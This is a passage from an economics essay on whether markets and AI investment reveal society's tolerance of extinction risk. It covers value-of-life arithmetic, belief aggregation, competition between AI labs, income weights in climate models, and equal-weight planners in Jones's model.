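Economists often value an American life at about $10 million, which means a typical person would pay about $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. At that rate, the extra risk to the investor's own life costs them 10 cents. But the investment adds the same risk for 330 million Americans, at a total cost of $33 million, not counting people in other countries.

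If the investor expects to earn $50,000 more from AI than from a safe investment, concern for their own safety would stop them only if they valued their life at more than $5 trillion, so even a very cautious person would invest.

Suppose the same person can vote on the whole $1 trillion of spending. Approving it could expose them to a 1 percent risk of death, which costs them about $100,000 at the same rate. They will vote against it unless they expect AI to benefit them by more than that. They can sensibly invest $1 million and also vote to stop everyone from investing, just as a driver can support a tax on petrol. An economist who saw only the investment would wrongly conclude that this person accepted a 1 percent risk of extinction.

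Richer people will pay more to stay alive, but this makes little difference to most investors. Someone with γ = 2 who consumes 100 times as much as a typical American gets only a ten-thousandth as much benefit from an extra dollar, so they would pay over 10,000 times as much to avoid the same risk of death. The 10 cents becomes a little more than $1,000, which is still far less than $50,000.

The same problem affects large companies. A company that spends $200 billion adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk. That added risk costs an executive who values their life at $10 million about $20,000, but it costs all Americans together $6.6 trillion.

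Realistically, some dollars invested in AI add more risk than others. A data centre that runs existing chatbots may add none, while a single training run for a powerful new model might add a lot. But whatever risk an investment adds, an investor who values their life as much as other Americans value theirs bears only one 330-millionth of the national cost.

### Optimists with money

People may also invest because they think a catastrophe is unlikely. Wealthier people's beliefs have more influence on market prices, as do their attitudes to risk. *Belief aggregation for representative agent models* (Zimper, 2022) shows how to find the probabilities a representative agent would need to produce the same prices as people who disagree. It assumes complete markets and a shared utility function. With log utility, the agent's probability is the average of everyone's probabilities weighted by their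 shares of wealth, which in this case equal the Negishi weights.

Suppose an optimist owns 80 percent of the wealth and thinks that a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening this year. A pessimist owns the other 20 percent and thinks the chance is 5 percent. The market's probability is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

while an average that counted the two people equally would be 2.55 percent.

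When γ is greater than 1, the optimist's opinion counts for even more. If both people have γ = 4, and the optimist accounts for 80 percent of consumption in normal times, Zimper's formula gives a market probability of about 0.3 percent. The pessimist buys insurance from the optimist, and each purchase means a disaster would hurt the pessimist less. When γ is high, this quickly reduces what the pessimist will pay for more insurance, so the price looks as though hardly anyone is worried.

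Even if everyone agreed, the price of insurance would be as ambiguous as the equity premium. Suppose a disaster would halve consumption, so that a dollar afterwards is worth 2^γ times as much as a dollar today. Ignoring impatience, someone who gives it a probability of π will pay π × 2^γ for insurance that pays $1. Consider two investors:

- Ana thinks the disaster has a 2 percent chance and has γ = 1, so she will pay 2% × 2 = 4 cents.
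- Ben thinks it has a 0.25 percent chance and has γ = 4, so he will pay 0.25% × 16 = 4 cents.

A dollar of insurance would cost 4 cents whether the market was full of people like Ana or people like Ben. If both became convinced that a new technology would add one percentage point to the chance of disaster, Ana would pay an extra 2 cents per dollar of insurance and Ben an extra 16. Ben was calm before the news because he thought disaster was unlikely, not because he was willing to accept the risk.

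*Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Chen, Joslin and Tran, 2010) shows how strongly a few optimists can affect prices. (Hui Chen, the first author, is not the Chen who wrote *Hedging the Singularity*.) In the main example, everyone has γ = 4 and agrees that a disaster would reduce total consumption by 40 percent. Pessimists expect a disaster about every 60 years, and optimists expect one about every 1,000 years.

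If pessimists own everything, they will pay about 13 cents a year for insurance that pays $1 in a disaster, although they think it has only a 1.7 percent chance of paying out. Optimists see selling this insurance as almost pure profit, and they sell so much that they could lose 70 percent of their consumption in a disaster, while the pessimists lose less than 40 percent. With γ = 4, someone who cuts their loss from 40 to 35 percent will demand an equity premium about 40 percent smaller.

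The first two columns of the table show Chen and colleagues' results for the equity premium, measured using the pessimists' probabilities. The last column shows the γ that an economist would infer from that premium by assuming that the pessimists' probabilities are right and that everyone shares them.

| Wealth held by optimists | Equity premium | Inferred γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 3.1 |
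| 20% | 1.7% | 2.4 |

The economist would conclude that investors had become much more tolerant of risk, although everyone's risk aversion (γ) is still 4. Greater pessimism can even make the equity premium smaller. If the pessimists expect a disaster every 40 years instead of every 60, the premium rises to 6.8 percent when they own everything, but it falls below 1 percent once optimists own more than 8.5 percent of wealth. This is because the pessimists buy so much insurance that they have less reason to avoid shares.

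Optimists can also stay rich for a long time when they are wrong. Even if the pessimists are right, there is a 43 percent chance of no disaster in 50 years. Optimists who begin with 10 percent of the wealth will own 12.2 percent after 50 years without a disaster, because they collect premiums and never pay a claim.

Chen, Joslin and Tran (2012) warn economists against inferring the probability of disaster from asset prices, because prices mostly reflect the beliefs of a small group of optimists. Optimists may have less influence on prices in practice, since sellers of disaster insurance would probably have to set money aside to prove that they could pay. The model also covers only disasters with survivors.

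Optimists can affect investment without any insurance market. A company needs money only from people who like its prospects, and those who think it is dangerous can't cancel that investment by refusing to contribute. They can bet against a listed company's shares, but this is costly, and they usually can't bet against a private company.

Whether this makes society look more tolerant of risk than it is depends on who the optimists are. In a related problem, Calvet, Grandmont and Lemaire find in *Aggregation of Heterogenous Beliefs and Asset Pricing in Complete Financial Markets* that if investors who are richer or less risk-averse tend to be more pessimistic, an observer who uses the population's average belief will overestimate risk aversion. If those investors are instead more optimistic about AI than everyone else, the observer should underestimate society's risk aversion.

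Optimism can't explain everyone's behaviour, though. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. According to The State of AI, a news site, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent and says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He still works there, but Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of his colleagues resigned in September 2026, warning that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

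### If rivals will build it anyway

People who think AI is very dangerous may still build it if they expect somebody else will build it if they don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also says that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom and that companies need to slow down. Quartz reports that he described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in an earlier essay.

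Anthropic gave investors a similar account. According to Mowshowitz, it said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. He also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't adopt most of its own proposals for slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too.

This changes what the decision to build reveals. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks the chance of extinction is 15 percent if the company continues and 16 percent if it closes, because less careful rivals would take its customers and staff. Even someone who refused to accept any increase in extinction risk would then keep the company open. An observer might think the head accepted a 15 percent risk in return for profit, but the head believes that staying open reduces the risk by one percentage point.

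Amodei seems to see his choice in roughly this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, his estimate of 10 to 25 percent isn't the risk he thinks Anthropic adds.

Competition can also produce very different risks from the same preferences. Suppose two laboratories can either race or go slowly. The chance of extinction is 2 percent if both go slowly, 5 percent if one races and 5.5 percent if both race. The head of each laboratory would accept at most one extra percentage point of risk to get ahead or avoid falling behind.

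If each side expects the other to go slowly, neither will race, because racing would add three percentage points to a total risk of 2 percent. If each expects the other to race, joining in adds only half a point, so both will race and the total risk will be 5.5 percent. Because the outcome depends entirely on these expectations, a trustworthy agreement could lower the risk from 5.5 to 2 percent without making anyone more cautious.

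The weakness of this explanation is that a company that wanted to race for profit would also say its rivals left it no choice. Each company's spending also gives the others a reason to spend more. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't accept that racing is necessary yet. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues that developers should pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown, and should resume only if China is determined to race regardless.

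Ordinary investors may feel a similar pressure. Some may buy AI shares to protect themselves against losing their jobs, as in *Hedging the Singularity*. Others may save more to compete for control of AI labour, and Maresca (2025) argues in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that this competition leaves them all worse off.

### The people in charge would die too

There is a good case that investment in AI reveals something about tolerance of catastrophe risk, at least for the people who control the investment. They would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and a founder who can stop a major project has far more influence over the risk than someone who owns $1 million of shares.

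Extra money should be a poor reason for very rich people to risk their lives. The person in the previous section has utility 7 − 1/c, where typical consumption is one unit and γ is 2. If they consume 1,000 times the typical amount, their utility is close to its limit of 7. They would give up seven-eighths of their consumption to avoid a one-time 1 in 1,000 risk of death, because consuming 125 times the typical amount is nearly as good. If γ were 1 and they valued life equally at typical consumption, they would give up only about 1.3 percent.

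So a very rich founder with γ = 2 would not, for money alone, run a company that they believed added even 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. A founder who keeps running an AI company may have a lower γ, think that the company doesn't increase the risk, or want something other than money. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A founder's decision to continue rules out some combinations of beliefs and preferences but leaves many others possible.

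Company leaders can also choose to slow down. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He says no incident prompted the delay, and calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

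As a rough calculation, suppose that such a delay costs Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion. The delay then costs about $1.7 billion. Suppose also that it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If people value their own lives at $10 million each, the extra safety is worth $7,000 in total to Anthropic's seven founders and about $330 billion to all Americans. On these assumptions, concern for other people could explain the founders' decision, but fear for their own lives could hardly do so.

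Business reasons could also explain the delay. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, and a reputation for caution may help it with customers and regulators. Lifland calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, not weeks. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up some speed for safety, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept before stopping.

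### What would count as evidence of tolerance?

A choice reveals tolerance of catastrophe only if the people making it believe that it raises the total risk and that they could avoid the increase by choosing differently. To apply the result to a whole society, we would also need to know that they were weighing the danger to everyone, not just to themselves.

Decisions about particular safety measures could meet these conditions. Suppose a laboratory's own experts conclude that a $1 billion measure would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the cost is too small to help its rivals. If the leaders accept this estimate and still refuse to pay, they value preventing extinction at less than

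$1 billion / 0.001 = $1 trillion,

or about $3,000 for each American. This would be strong evidence of tolerance, because neither optimism nor competition could explain the refusal. Companies would have to publish their risk estimates and the measures they rejected before outsiders could make such a calculation.

Offering a pause would be another good test. If every other major developer, including those in China, agreed to a pause that inspectors could verify, a company that refused could no longer say that its rivals would build the technology anyway. Refusing would show that its leaders either thought the danger was small or preferred the gamble. A private record of their risk estimates could help distinguish the two.

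Amodei partly answers this question in the passage that Lifland quotes, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Competition could explain why Anthropic continues if a pause were only infeasible. But he also argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His appeal to benefits suggests that he would accept some risk even without competition, but he doesn't say how much.

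Shareholder votes could provide evidence about a wider group. A company could give its shareholders its best estimate of a project's danger, then ask them whether to continue. They would be voting on the whole project and all of its risk, unlike someone deciding whether to buy a few more shares. But each share usually carries one vote, so the result would still give the most weight to the largest shareholders.

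## What changes when everyone counts equally?

Giving everyone an equal say would reduce the influence of the rich, but markets also differ from societies in who bears risk. People in a market choose how much risk to take, while a disaster that hits a whole society also exposes people who would have paid to avoid it. This difference matters even if everyone is equally rich, and it is easiest to see with disasters that everyone survives.

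### When nobody can opt out

The example population has ten people with $700,000 each and γ = 2, and ninety people with about $33,000 each and γ = 6. Suppose their consumption is proportional to their wealth, and that AI has a 90 percent chance of raising everyone's consumption by half and a 10 percent chance of halving it.

A person's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount they would consider as good as a gamble. The ten rich people would consider this gamble equivalent to a guaranteed 25 percent rise in consumption, while the other ninety would consider it equivalent to a guaranteed 21 percent fall.

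If they can trade beforehand, all hundred people can be better off. The ten could promise the ninety their old consumption if AI goes badly and 3 percent more if it goes well, and keep the rest. The ten's consumption would then rise by 70 percent if AI goes well and fall by 71 percent if it goes badly, a gamble they would consider as good as a guaranteed gain of 14 percent.

Without this trade, going ahead would force ninety people into a gamble they would give up a fifth of their consumption to avoid. So even if everyone in a market is content with a risk, they may not accept it when they can't pass it on to someone bolder.

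### From wealth shares to a head count

Market risk aversion, Γ, is a harmonic mean of individual risk aversion, γ, because cautious people take less risk and so have less effect on its price. When everyone must bear the same percentage risk, cautious people can't reduce their exposure. The fraction of wealth that someone would pay to avoid a modest risk is roughly γ times half its variance, so the relevant average is an arithmetic mean of γ.

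Suppose a coin toss will raise or lower everyone's wealth by 10 percent. To avoid it, the ten would each pay 1 percent of their wealth, or $7,000, and the ninety would each pay 2.9 percent, or about $960. All hundred together would pay about $156,000. If they could trade the risk, the ten would take on 87.5 percent of it, and the total would fall to about $125,000.

Balter and Schweizer's *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) studies a planner who makes one decision for people with different γs. Its main application is a pension fund, but it also mentions national defence, which has to be the same for everyone in a country. The planner works out each person's certainty equivalent, then applies a second utility function to these certainty equivalents before adding them up. The curvature of this function, η, measures how much the planner dislikes inequality.

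A planner with η = 0 is neutral about inequality and simply adds up dollars. This weights people by their initial wealth, and for modest risks the planner's risk aversion is

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2.

A planner with η = 1 uses logarithms, so a 1 percent loss counts the same whether the person is rich or poor. This planner acts on the plain average of everyone's γ, which is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6.

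The table compares these figures with the two harmonic means for the same population.

| | Weighted by wealth | Weighted by head |
|---|---|---|
| People choose their own exposure | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Everyone has the same exposure | 3.2 | 5.6 |

Sharing the risk alone raises the figure from 2.5 to 3.2, with the wealth weights unchanged. Weighting people equally instead of by wealth then raises it to 5.6, so wealth accounts for most of the difference between the market and the equal-weight planner in this population.

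In other populations, most of the difference comes from sharing the risk. In the earlier example of two equally rich people with γs of 1 and 33, it raises the figure from 1.9 to 17. A market can therefore greatly overstate people's tolerance of a shared risk even when the rich are no bolder than anyone else.

This may also be true of real populations. With a wide spread of risk tolerance and a correlation of 0.1 between tolerance and wealth, the household evidence gave a Γ of 4.0 and a head-count figure of 5.0. If risk tolerance follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the plain average of γ is 7.8, so sharing the risk matters more than wealth. With the narrow spread, the plain average is only 5.04 and sharing hardly matters. Surveys probably exaggerate the spread because some of the variation in people's answers is noise, so the truth may lie in between.

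The equal-weight planner can also accept more risk than the market's Γ implies. If the two groups swapped their γs, for example, the market's Γ would be 3.75 and the plain average would be 2.4.

### The cost of using the wrong average

Suppose a planner has to choose one level of stock market risk for everyone in the example population. Shares again return 6.4 percent more than a safe bond, with a volatility of 16 percent. The table shows the guaranteed extra return per year that each group would consider as good as each policy.

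| Policy | Share of wealth in stocks | Value to people with γ = 2 | Value to people with γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses | 125% or 42% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Planner uses the market's Γ of 2.5 | 100% | 3.8% | −1.3% |
| Planner uses 3.2 | 78% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Planner uses 5.6 | 45% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

A planner who took the market's Γ as society's attitude to risk would make ninety of the hundred people worse off than if they owned no shares. If the planner used 5.6 instead, those ninety would do almost as well as if they had chosen for themselves, but the ten bold people would lose more than two-fifths of their possible gain. No single policy suits both groups, so choosing one means judging whose losses matter more.

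The 3.2 figure also applies only to modest risks over short periods. Over a long period, the bold group's certainty equivalents grow much larger than the cautious group's, so a planner who adds up dollars gives the bold group even more weight. With the stock market figures above, this planner's risk aversion falls to about 2.2 over 30 years. The planner would also want to change the policy later, when fewer years remained. A planner with η = 1 always uses 5.6, so it has neither problem.

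Planners who dislike inequality more than this give extra weight to the poor. With η = 2, the planner's risk aversion for modest risks is 5.98, nearly the same as the poorer group's. As η rises without limit, the planner's choices approach those of the most cautious person in the population.

Balter and Schweizer's method is less suitable for catastrophes because their planner cares only about each person's certainty equivalent. A 1 percent chance that everyone loses half their consumption together is therefore no worse than an independent 1 percent chance for each person. In the second case, about one person in a hundred would lose half their consumption, and the others could help them. Someone who thinks it is worse for a whole society to suffer at once would want a more cautious planner.

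### Equal weight needs a common scale

An equal-weight social welfare function adds up people's utilities, which is difficult when their utility functions have different shapes. As Balter and Schweizer point out, multiplying someone's utility by a huge number wouldn't change any of their choices, but it would let them dominate the total. Even changing the unit of money changes the weights. With the usual formula, measuring consumption in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes the marginal utility of someone with γ = 6 a trillion times larger relative to that of someone with γ = 2. "Equal weight" therefore has a definite meaning only after we decide how to compare people, for example by assuming that an extra dollar does the same good for everyone at some reference level of consumption. Certainty equivalents avoid this problem because they are amounts of money, but the planner still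 has to choose η.

### How climate economists weight rich and poor

Climate economists have argued about market weights for decades. They calculate how high a carbon price (a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide) should be using integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. One of the best known, RICE by William Nordhaus and colleagues, divides the world into 12 regions.

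A model that counted everyone equally and allowed transfers between regions would recommend transferring enormous sums from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar does more good there. RICE and several similar models prevent this with Negishi weights, which make an extra dollar count the same in every region. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025), the modellers' reasons were practical. They considered large international transfers politically unrealistic, and they wanted the same carbon price everywhere so that the world would cut emissions at the lowest cost.

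*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes a modeller who called these weights each region's "dollar voting rights". Another group of modellers wrote that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

Stanton objects that the weights treat the current distribution of income as fixed and make the welfare of rich people count for more. She also finds the weights inconsistent, because the models assume that an extra dollar matters less to richer people in comparisons between generations but not in comparisons between regions.

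RICE's utility function has a curvature of 1.5. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will consume about 7 times as much as people today, so the model values an extra dollar for them only about 5 percent as much, even before any discount for waiting. In Lang's version of RICE, Africa's Negishi weight in 2025 is about one-seventieth of the United States'. This implies that Americans consume about 17 times as much per person as Africans, yet the model values an extra dollar equally in both places.

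The weights also don't reproduce a market exactly. Negishi gave each person one permanent weight, but RICE recalculates the weights for every period. Lang reports that other economists have shown that the recalculation distorts the trade-off between present and future consumption, so the outcome isn't strictly efficient.

Stanton suggests publishing results with and without the weights so that policymakers can see the difference. A modeller can remove the weights, so that everyone counts equally, and still avoid recommending huge transfers by adding a separate rule that no money may move between regions. Lang compares the two approaches this way.

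### How much equal weights change the carbon price

The table shows Lang's results when the model discounts future well-being by 1.5 percent a year. Prices are in 2022 dollars.

| | Carbon price in 2025, per tonne | Total emissions | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | – | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 in Africa to $338 in the United States | 21% lower | 2.60°C |

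With a single world carbon price, weighting everyone equally raises that price by only about 15 percent. The discount rate matters far more. Lowering the discount rate on future well-being to 0.1 percent a year raises the price with Negishi weights from $25 to about $100.

Equal weights have a larger effect when carbon prices can differ between regions. Rich regions then cut emissions much more than they would with Negishi weights, because losing a dollar reduces their well-being less, and the poorest regions cut less. The extra cuts in richer regions are larger than the extra emissions in poorer ones. Each tonne cut costs more money than it would under a single world price, but reduces well-being less.

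Africa accounts for most of the increase in the single world price. In the model, it suffers the greatest damage from warming relative to its economy, and its population grows fastest. Lang calculates that the world price that would be best for Africa alone is $64, compared with $30 for the United States and $7 for Russia. If Africa suffered only as much damage from a given rise in temperature as the United States, peak warming under the equal-weight world price would be 3.00°C, the same as with Negishi weights.

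These results come from one model that leaves out inequality within regions. The model also has no uncertainty, so it shows the effect of weighting people differently but not of differences in their attitudes to risk.

### Equal weights are not always stricter

Lang proves that with two regions and one world price, equal weights raise that price only if the poorer region wants a higher price than the richer one. Lang also says that, under some simplifying assumptions, the Negishi price is "one dollar, one vote" and the equal-weight price is approximately "one person, one vote".

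Suppose the poorer region has 3.7 times as many people as the richer one, while income per person is 3.2 times higher in the richer one, as in Lang's figures for 2023. The poorer region then has 79 percent of the people and 54 percent of the income. If it wants a carbon price of $60 and the richer region wants $30, market weights give

0.54 × $60 + 0.46 × $30 = $46,

while equal weights with log utility give $54. If the poorer region wants $30 and the richer one wants $60, market weights give $44 and equal weights give only $36.

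The averages of 3.2 and 5.6 in the example population follow the same pattern. Counting everyone equally makes the planner more cautious there because the poorer group has a higher γ and everyone faces the same percentage risk.

If the losses are uneven, the poorer group may favor AI more than the richer group does, even with a higher γ. Suppose again that AI has a 90 percent chance of raising everyone's consumption by half, but now the bad outcome is a financial crash that halves the consumption of the ten rich people, who own most of the capital, and reduces everyone else's by only 10 percent. The other ninety now consider the gamble as good as a guaranteed 28 percent gain, compared with 25 percent for the ten. Whether weighting everyone equally would mean accepting less AI risk therefore depends on who would bear the losses and who would get the benefits, as well as on how γ varies with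 wealth.

### The case for market weights

The most modest defence of Negishi weights is that they only help to find the market outcome and aren't meant as ethical advice. Lang quotes Nordhaus as saying that if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". This defence is reasonable for a forecasting tool, but it doesn't justify treating the model's carbon price, or a market's tolerance of AI risk, as a recommendation.

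A stronger defence is that societies should first make the economy as productive as possible and then share the proceeds through taxes. Suppose everyone in the example population had γ = 2. A dollar would then be worth 441 times as much to one of the ninety as to one of the ten, because the ten are 21 times richer. An equal-weight planner who couldn't move money between people would reject a project that cost a poor person $1 and gave a rich person $400. That seems wasteful if the rich person could pay the poor person $2.

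Economists call this the potential compensation test, or the Kaldor–Hicks test. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) shows that adding up costs and benefits in ordinary dollars, as this test does, is equivalent to using a social welfare function with Negishi weights.

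They find market weights easiest to defend when the people who pay for a policy also benefit from it, or when something else, such as the tax system, compensates the losers. Neither condition holds for climate change. Americans who burn fossil fuels get all the energy but bear only a small part of the damage, and no world tax authority exists to compensate people in Niger.

Stanton quotes a more general objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who concluded that such compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners do compensate the losers, we can judge the result directly and don't need the test. If they don't, it is unclear why the policy is an improvement.

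Even when governments can redistribute money, they can't always choose the size of a policy first and address its fairness later. As Lang notes, people's willingness to pay for lower emissions generally depends on their income, so the efficient amount of climate policy depends on who has the money. The same is true of protection from an AI disaster. If redistribution gave poorer people more money, they could pay more for safety, and the efficient level of safety would probably change.

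The argument for market weights is fairly good when applied to the ordinary economic effects of AI. If AI makes its owners rich and puts other people out of work, a government can tax the owners and support those who lost their jobs. The argument is weaker for a disaster that hurts nearly everyone, because there may be few winners left to pay. The argument also requires the government to actually redistribute the money.

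After extinction, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation, so the winners would have to pay in advance. If a project adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, compensating all Americans at the earlier figure of about $100,000 per person would cost $33 trillion. That is 33 times the AI spending in the earlier example, and it leaves out everyone in other countries. No AI company is offering such a payment, though the project might be valuable enough to justify it.

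### What governments do

Governments that weight costs and benefits by income usually give each person a weight of

(reference consumption / own consumption)^η,

where η is again the curvature of the utility function. With η = 1.5, a dollar counts 2.8 times as much for someone who consumes half the reference amount, and about a third as much for someone who consumes twice that amount.

In the United States, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guide to analysing regulations, allowed agencies to use such weights. Little more than a year later, in January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the White House budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

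American agencies had never relied purely on market weights, though. Bressler and Heal explain that the agencies normally add up dollars without weighting them by income, but value every death the same, whether the person is rich or poor. They add that Britain also values all deaths equally, and that the German government weights damage by income when it estimates the cost of carbon emissions.

British guidance has moved further towards weighting. The Treasury's Green Book, the official guide to judging public spending, supported income weights for some policies in 2022. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the 2026 edition more strongly encourages officials to examine who gains and loses, and to use weights where relevant. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) also says that the effort spent developing a proposal should match its scale, cost, complexity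 and risk.

Applying the weights requires knowing who ends up with the benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits in one market can pass into others. For example, a better train service for a poor district may raise rents there, so landlords receive part of the gain. The benefits of AI could spread just as indirectly.

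Researchers use income weights less often than they used to. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, examined a database of 515 studies that estimate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and found that fewer than 5 percent of those published between 2020 and 2025 used the weights. They also note that η usually determines how a model treats risk, time and inequality together. A modeller who raises it to make a planner more cautious therefore also makes the planner care more about the poor and less about a richer future.

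We can apply income weights to shared risks without using a market's Γ. In the coin toss that changes everyone's wealth by 10 percent, the hundred people would pay an average of about $1,560 to avoid it. With η = 1 and average wealth as the reference, each dollar from the ten counts as 14 cents and each dollar from the ninety counts as $3. The weighted average is about $2,690, or 2.7 percent of average wealth, which is what a person with average wealth and a γ of 5.6 would pay.

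## Would equal weighting accept more or less risk of extinction?

To decide whether to risk extinction, a planner has to know how much better it is to be alive than dead, which can't be inferred from asset prices. That value depends on income, and it can make an equal-weight planner accept either less or more risk than the market.

### When is growth worth the danger?

In the simplest model in Jones, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, with a yearly chance δ that it kills everyone. Running it for one more year gives each person a chance δ of losing their utility, u(c), in every future year. If they survive, their consumption is permanently higher by a fraction g, which adds u′(c) × c × g to their utility each year. The planner keeps AI running while the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss. Dividing both by u′(c) × c gives

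δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of the person's own consumption. If an American's life is worth $10 million and they have 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones sets v at 6.

With the usual utility formula plus a constant, ū, that makes life better than death,

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

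Consumption is measured in multiples of the American average. If γ is 2, ū must be 7 for v to equal 6 at average consumption, so utility is 7 − 1/c. This is the person from the earlier examples whose utility could never rise above 7.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at a yearly risk of 1 percent. The first year's risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the growth, so the planner starts. The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, and the planner stops when v reaches 10, where the loss equals the growth. With γ = 1, that takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, it takes 4.5 years and a 57 percent rise. This is why the total risks in the first section were so different, at about a third for γ = 1 and 4 percent for γ = 2.

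If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the first year costs 12 percent of consumption and the planner never starts, whatever γ is. So once we know what people's lives are worth to them today, γ doesn't affect whether the planner begins. It affects how much growth the planner wants, because it determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (Jones says he made up both risk figures as illustrations.)

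### How much risk for a single gamble?

Jones also considers a one-time risk that people face when they first adopt AI. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the highest probability of extinction at which the planner would still adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the cutoff for three possible benefits of AI.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
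|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise the average American's utility only from 6 to 7, so extra consumption justifies little risk of extinction. Longer lives justify far more because this limit doesn't apply to them. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the ordinary death rate is another 1 percent, so a life is worth 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 67 years, and a 75 percent chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50. The planner would therefore accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction for longer lives alone.

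Some of this benefit comes from having more people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster when people live longer, and the planner counts everyone who will ever live. Someone who cares only about people alive today might give a different answer. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, placing more weight on the future through a much lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if they double.

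### The danger of borrowing γ from the market

For infinite consumption without longer lives, Jones's assumptions reduce the cutoff to a short formula:

δ* = 1 / (γ × [1 + 6(γ − 1)]).

In the example population, the market's Γ was 2.5, while the equal-weight planner's risk aversion for modest shared risks was 5.6. The formula gives a cutoff of 4.0 percent with 2.5 and 0.6 percent with 5.6. A planner who took γ from this market would accept more than six times as much risk as one who used the equal-weight figure.

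The main reason is the ceiling on utility. Infinite consumption would raise the average person's utility by 11 percent with γ = 2.5, but by less than 4 percent with γ = 5.6. Ordinary growth would eventually have brought people most of the way to that ceiling anyway, and sooner when γ is high.

This is the best support for the suspicion that markets overstate society's tolerance of extinction. However, if AI would also double how long people live, the same two values of γ give cutoffs of 28.0 and 25.5 percent. The choice of γ then hardly matters, because most of the benefit comes from extra years of life rather than extra consumption.

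### Richer people have more to lose

The calculation so far assumes everyone has average consumption. When γ is above 1, v(c) rises with consumption, so a rich person would give up more years' worth of consumption to stay alive than a poor person would. This is why Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on AI.

We can work out what each planner would do from one person's gains and losses. Suppose that AI raises person i's consumption by a fraction g_i and brings a chance δ of extinction. Using the reasoning behind Jones's rule, the change in that person's utility is

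u′(c_i) × c_i × (g_i − δv_i).

The person gains if δ is below g_i/v_i. An equal-weight planner adds up these changes and goes ahead if

Σ u′(c_i)c_i(g_i − δv_i) > 0.

A planner with Negishi weights divides each person's utility by their marginal utility, u′(c_i), which therefore drops out:

Σ c_i(g_i − δv_i) > 0.

The market-weight planner compares the total gain in dollars with the dollar value of everyone's life, while the equal-weight planner compares the total gain in utility with all the utility that extinction would destroy.

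Suppose the ten rich people in the example population account for 70 percent of consumption and the other ninety for 30 percent. Average consumption is one unit, and everyone has the same utility function, 7 − 1/c, so the groups differ only in consumption.

| | Each of the ten | Each of the ninety |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 7 | 0.33 |
| Utility | 6.86 | 4 |
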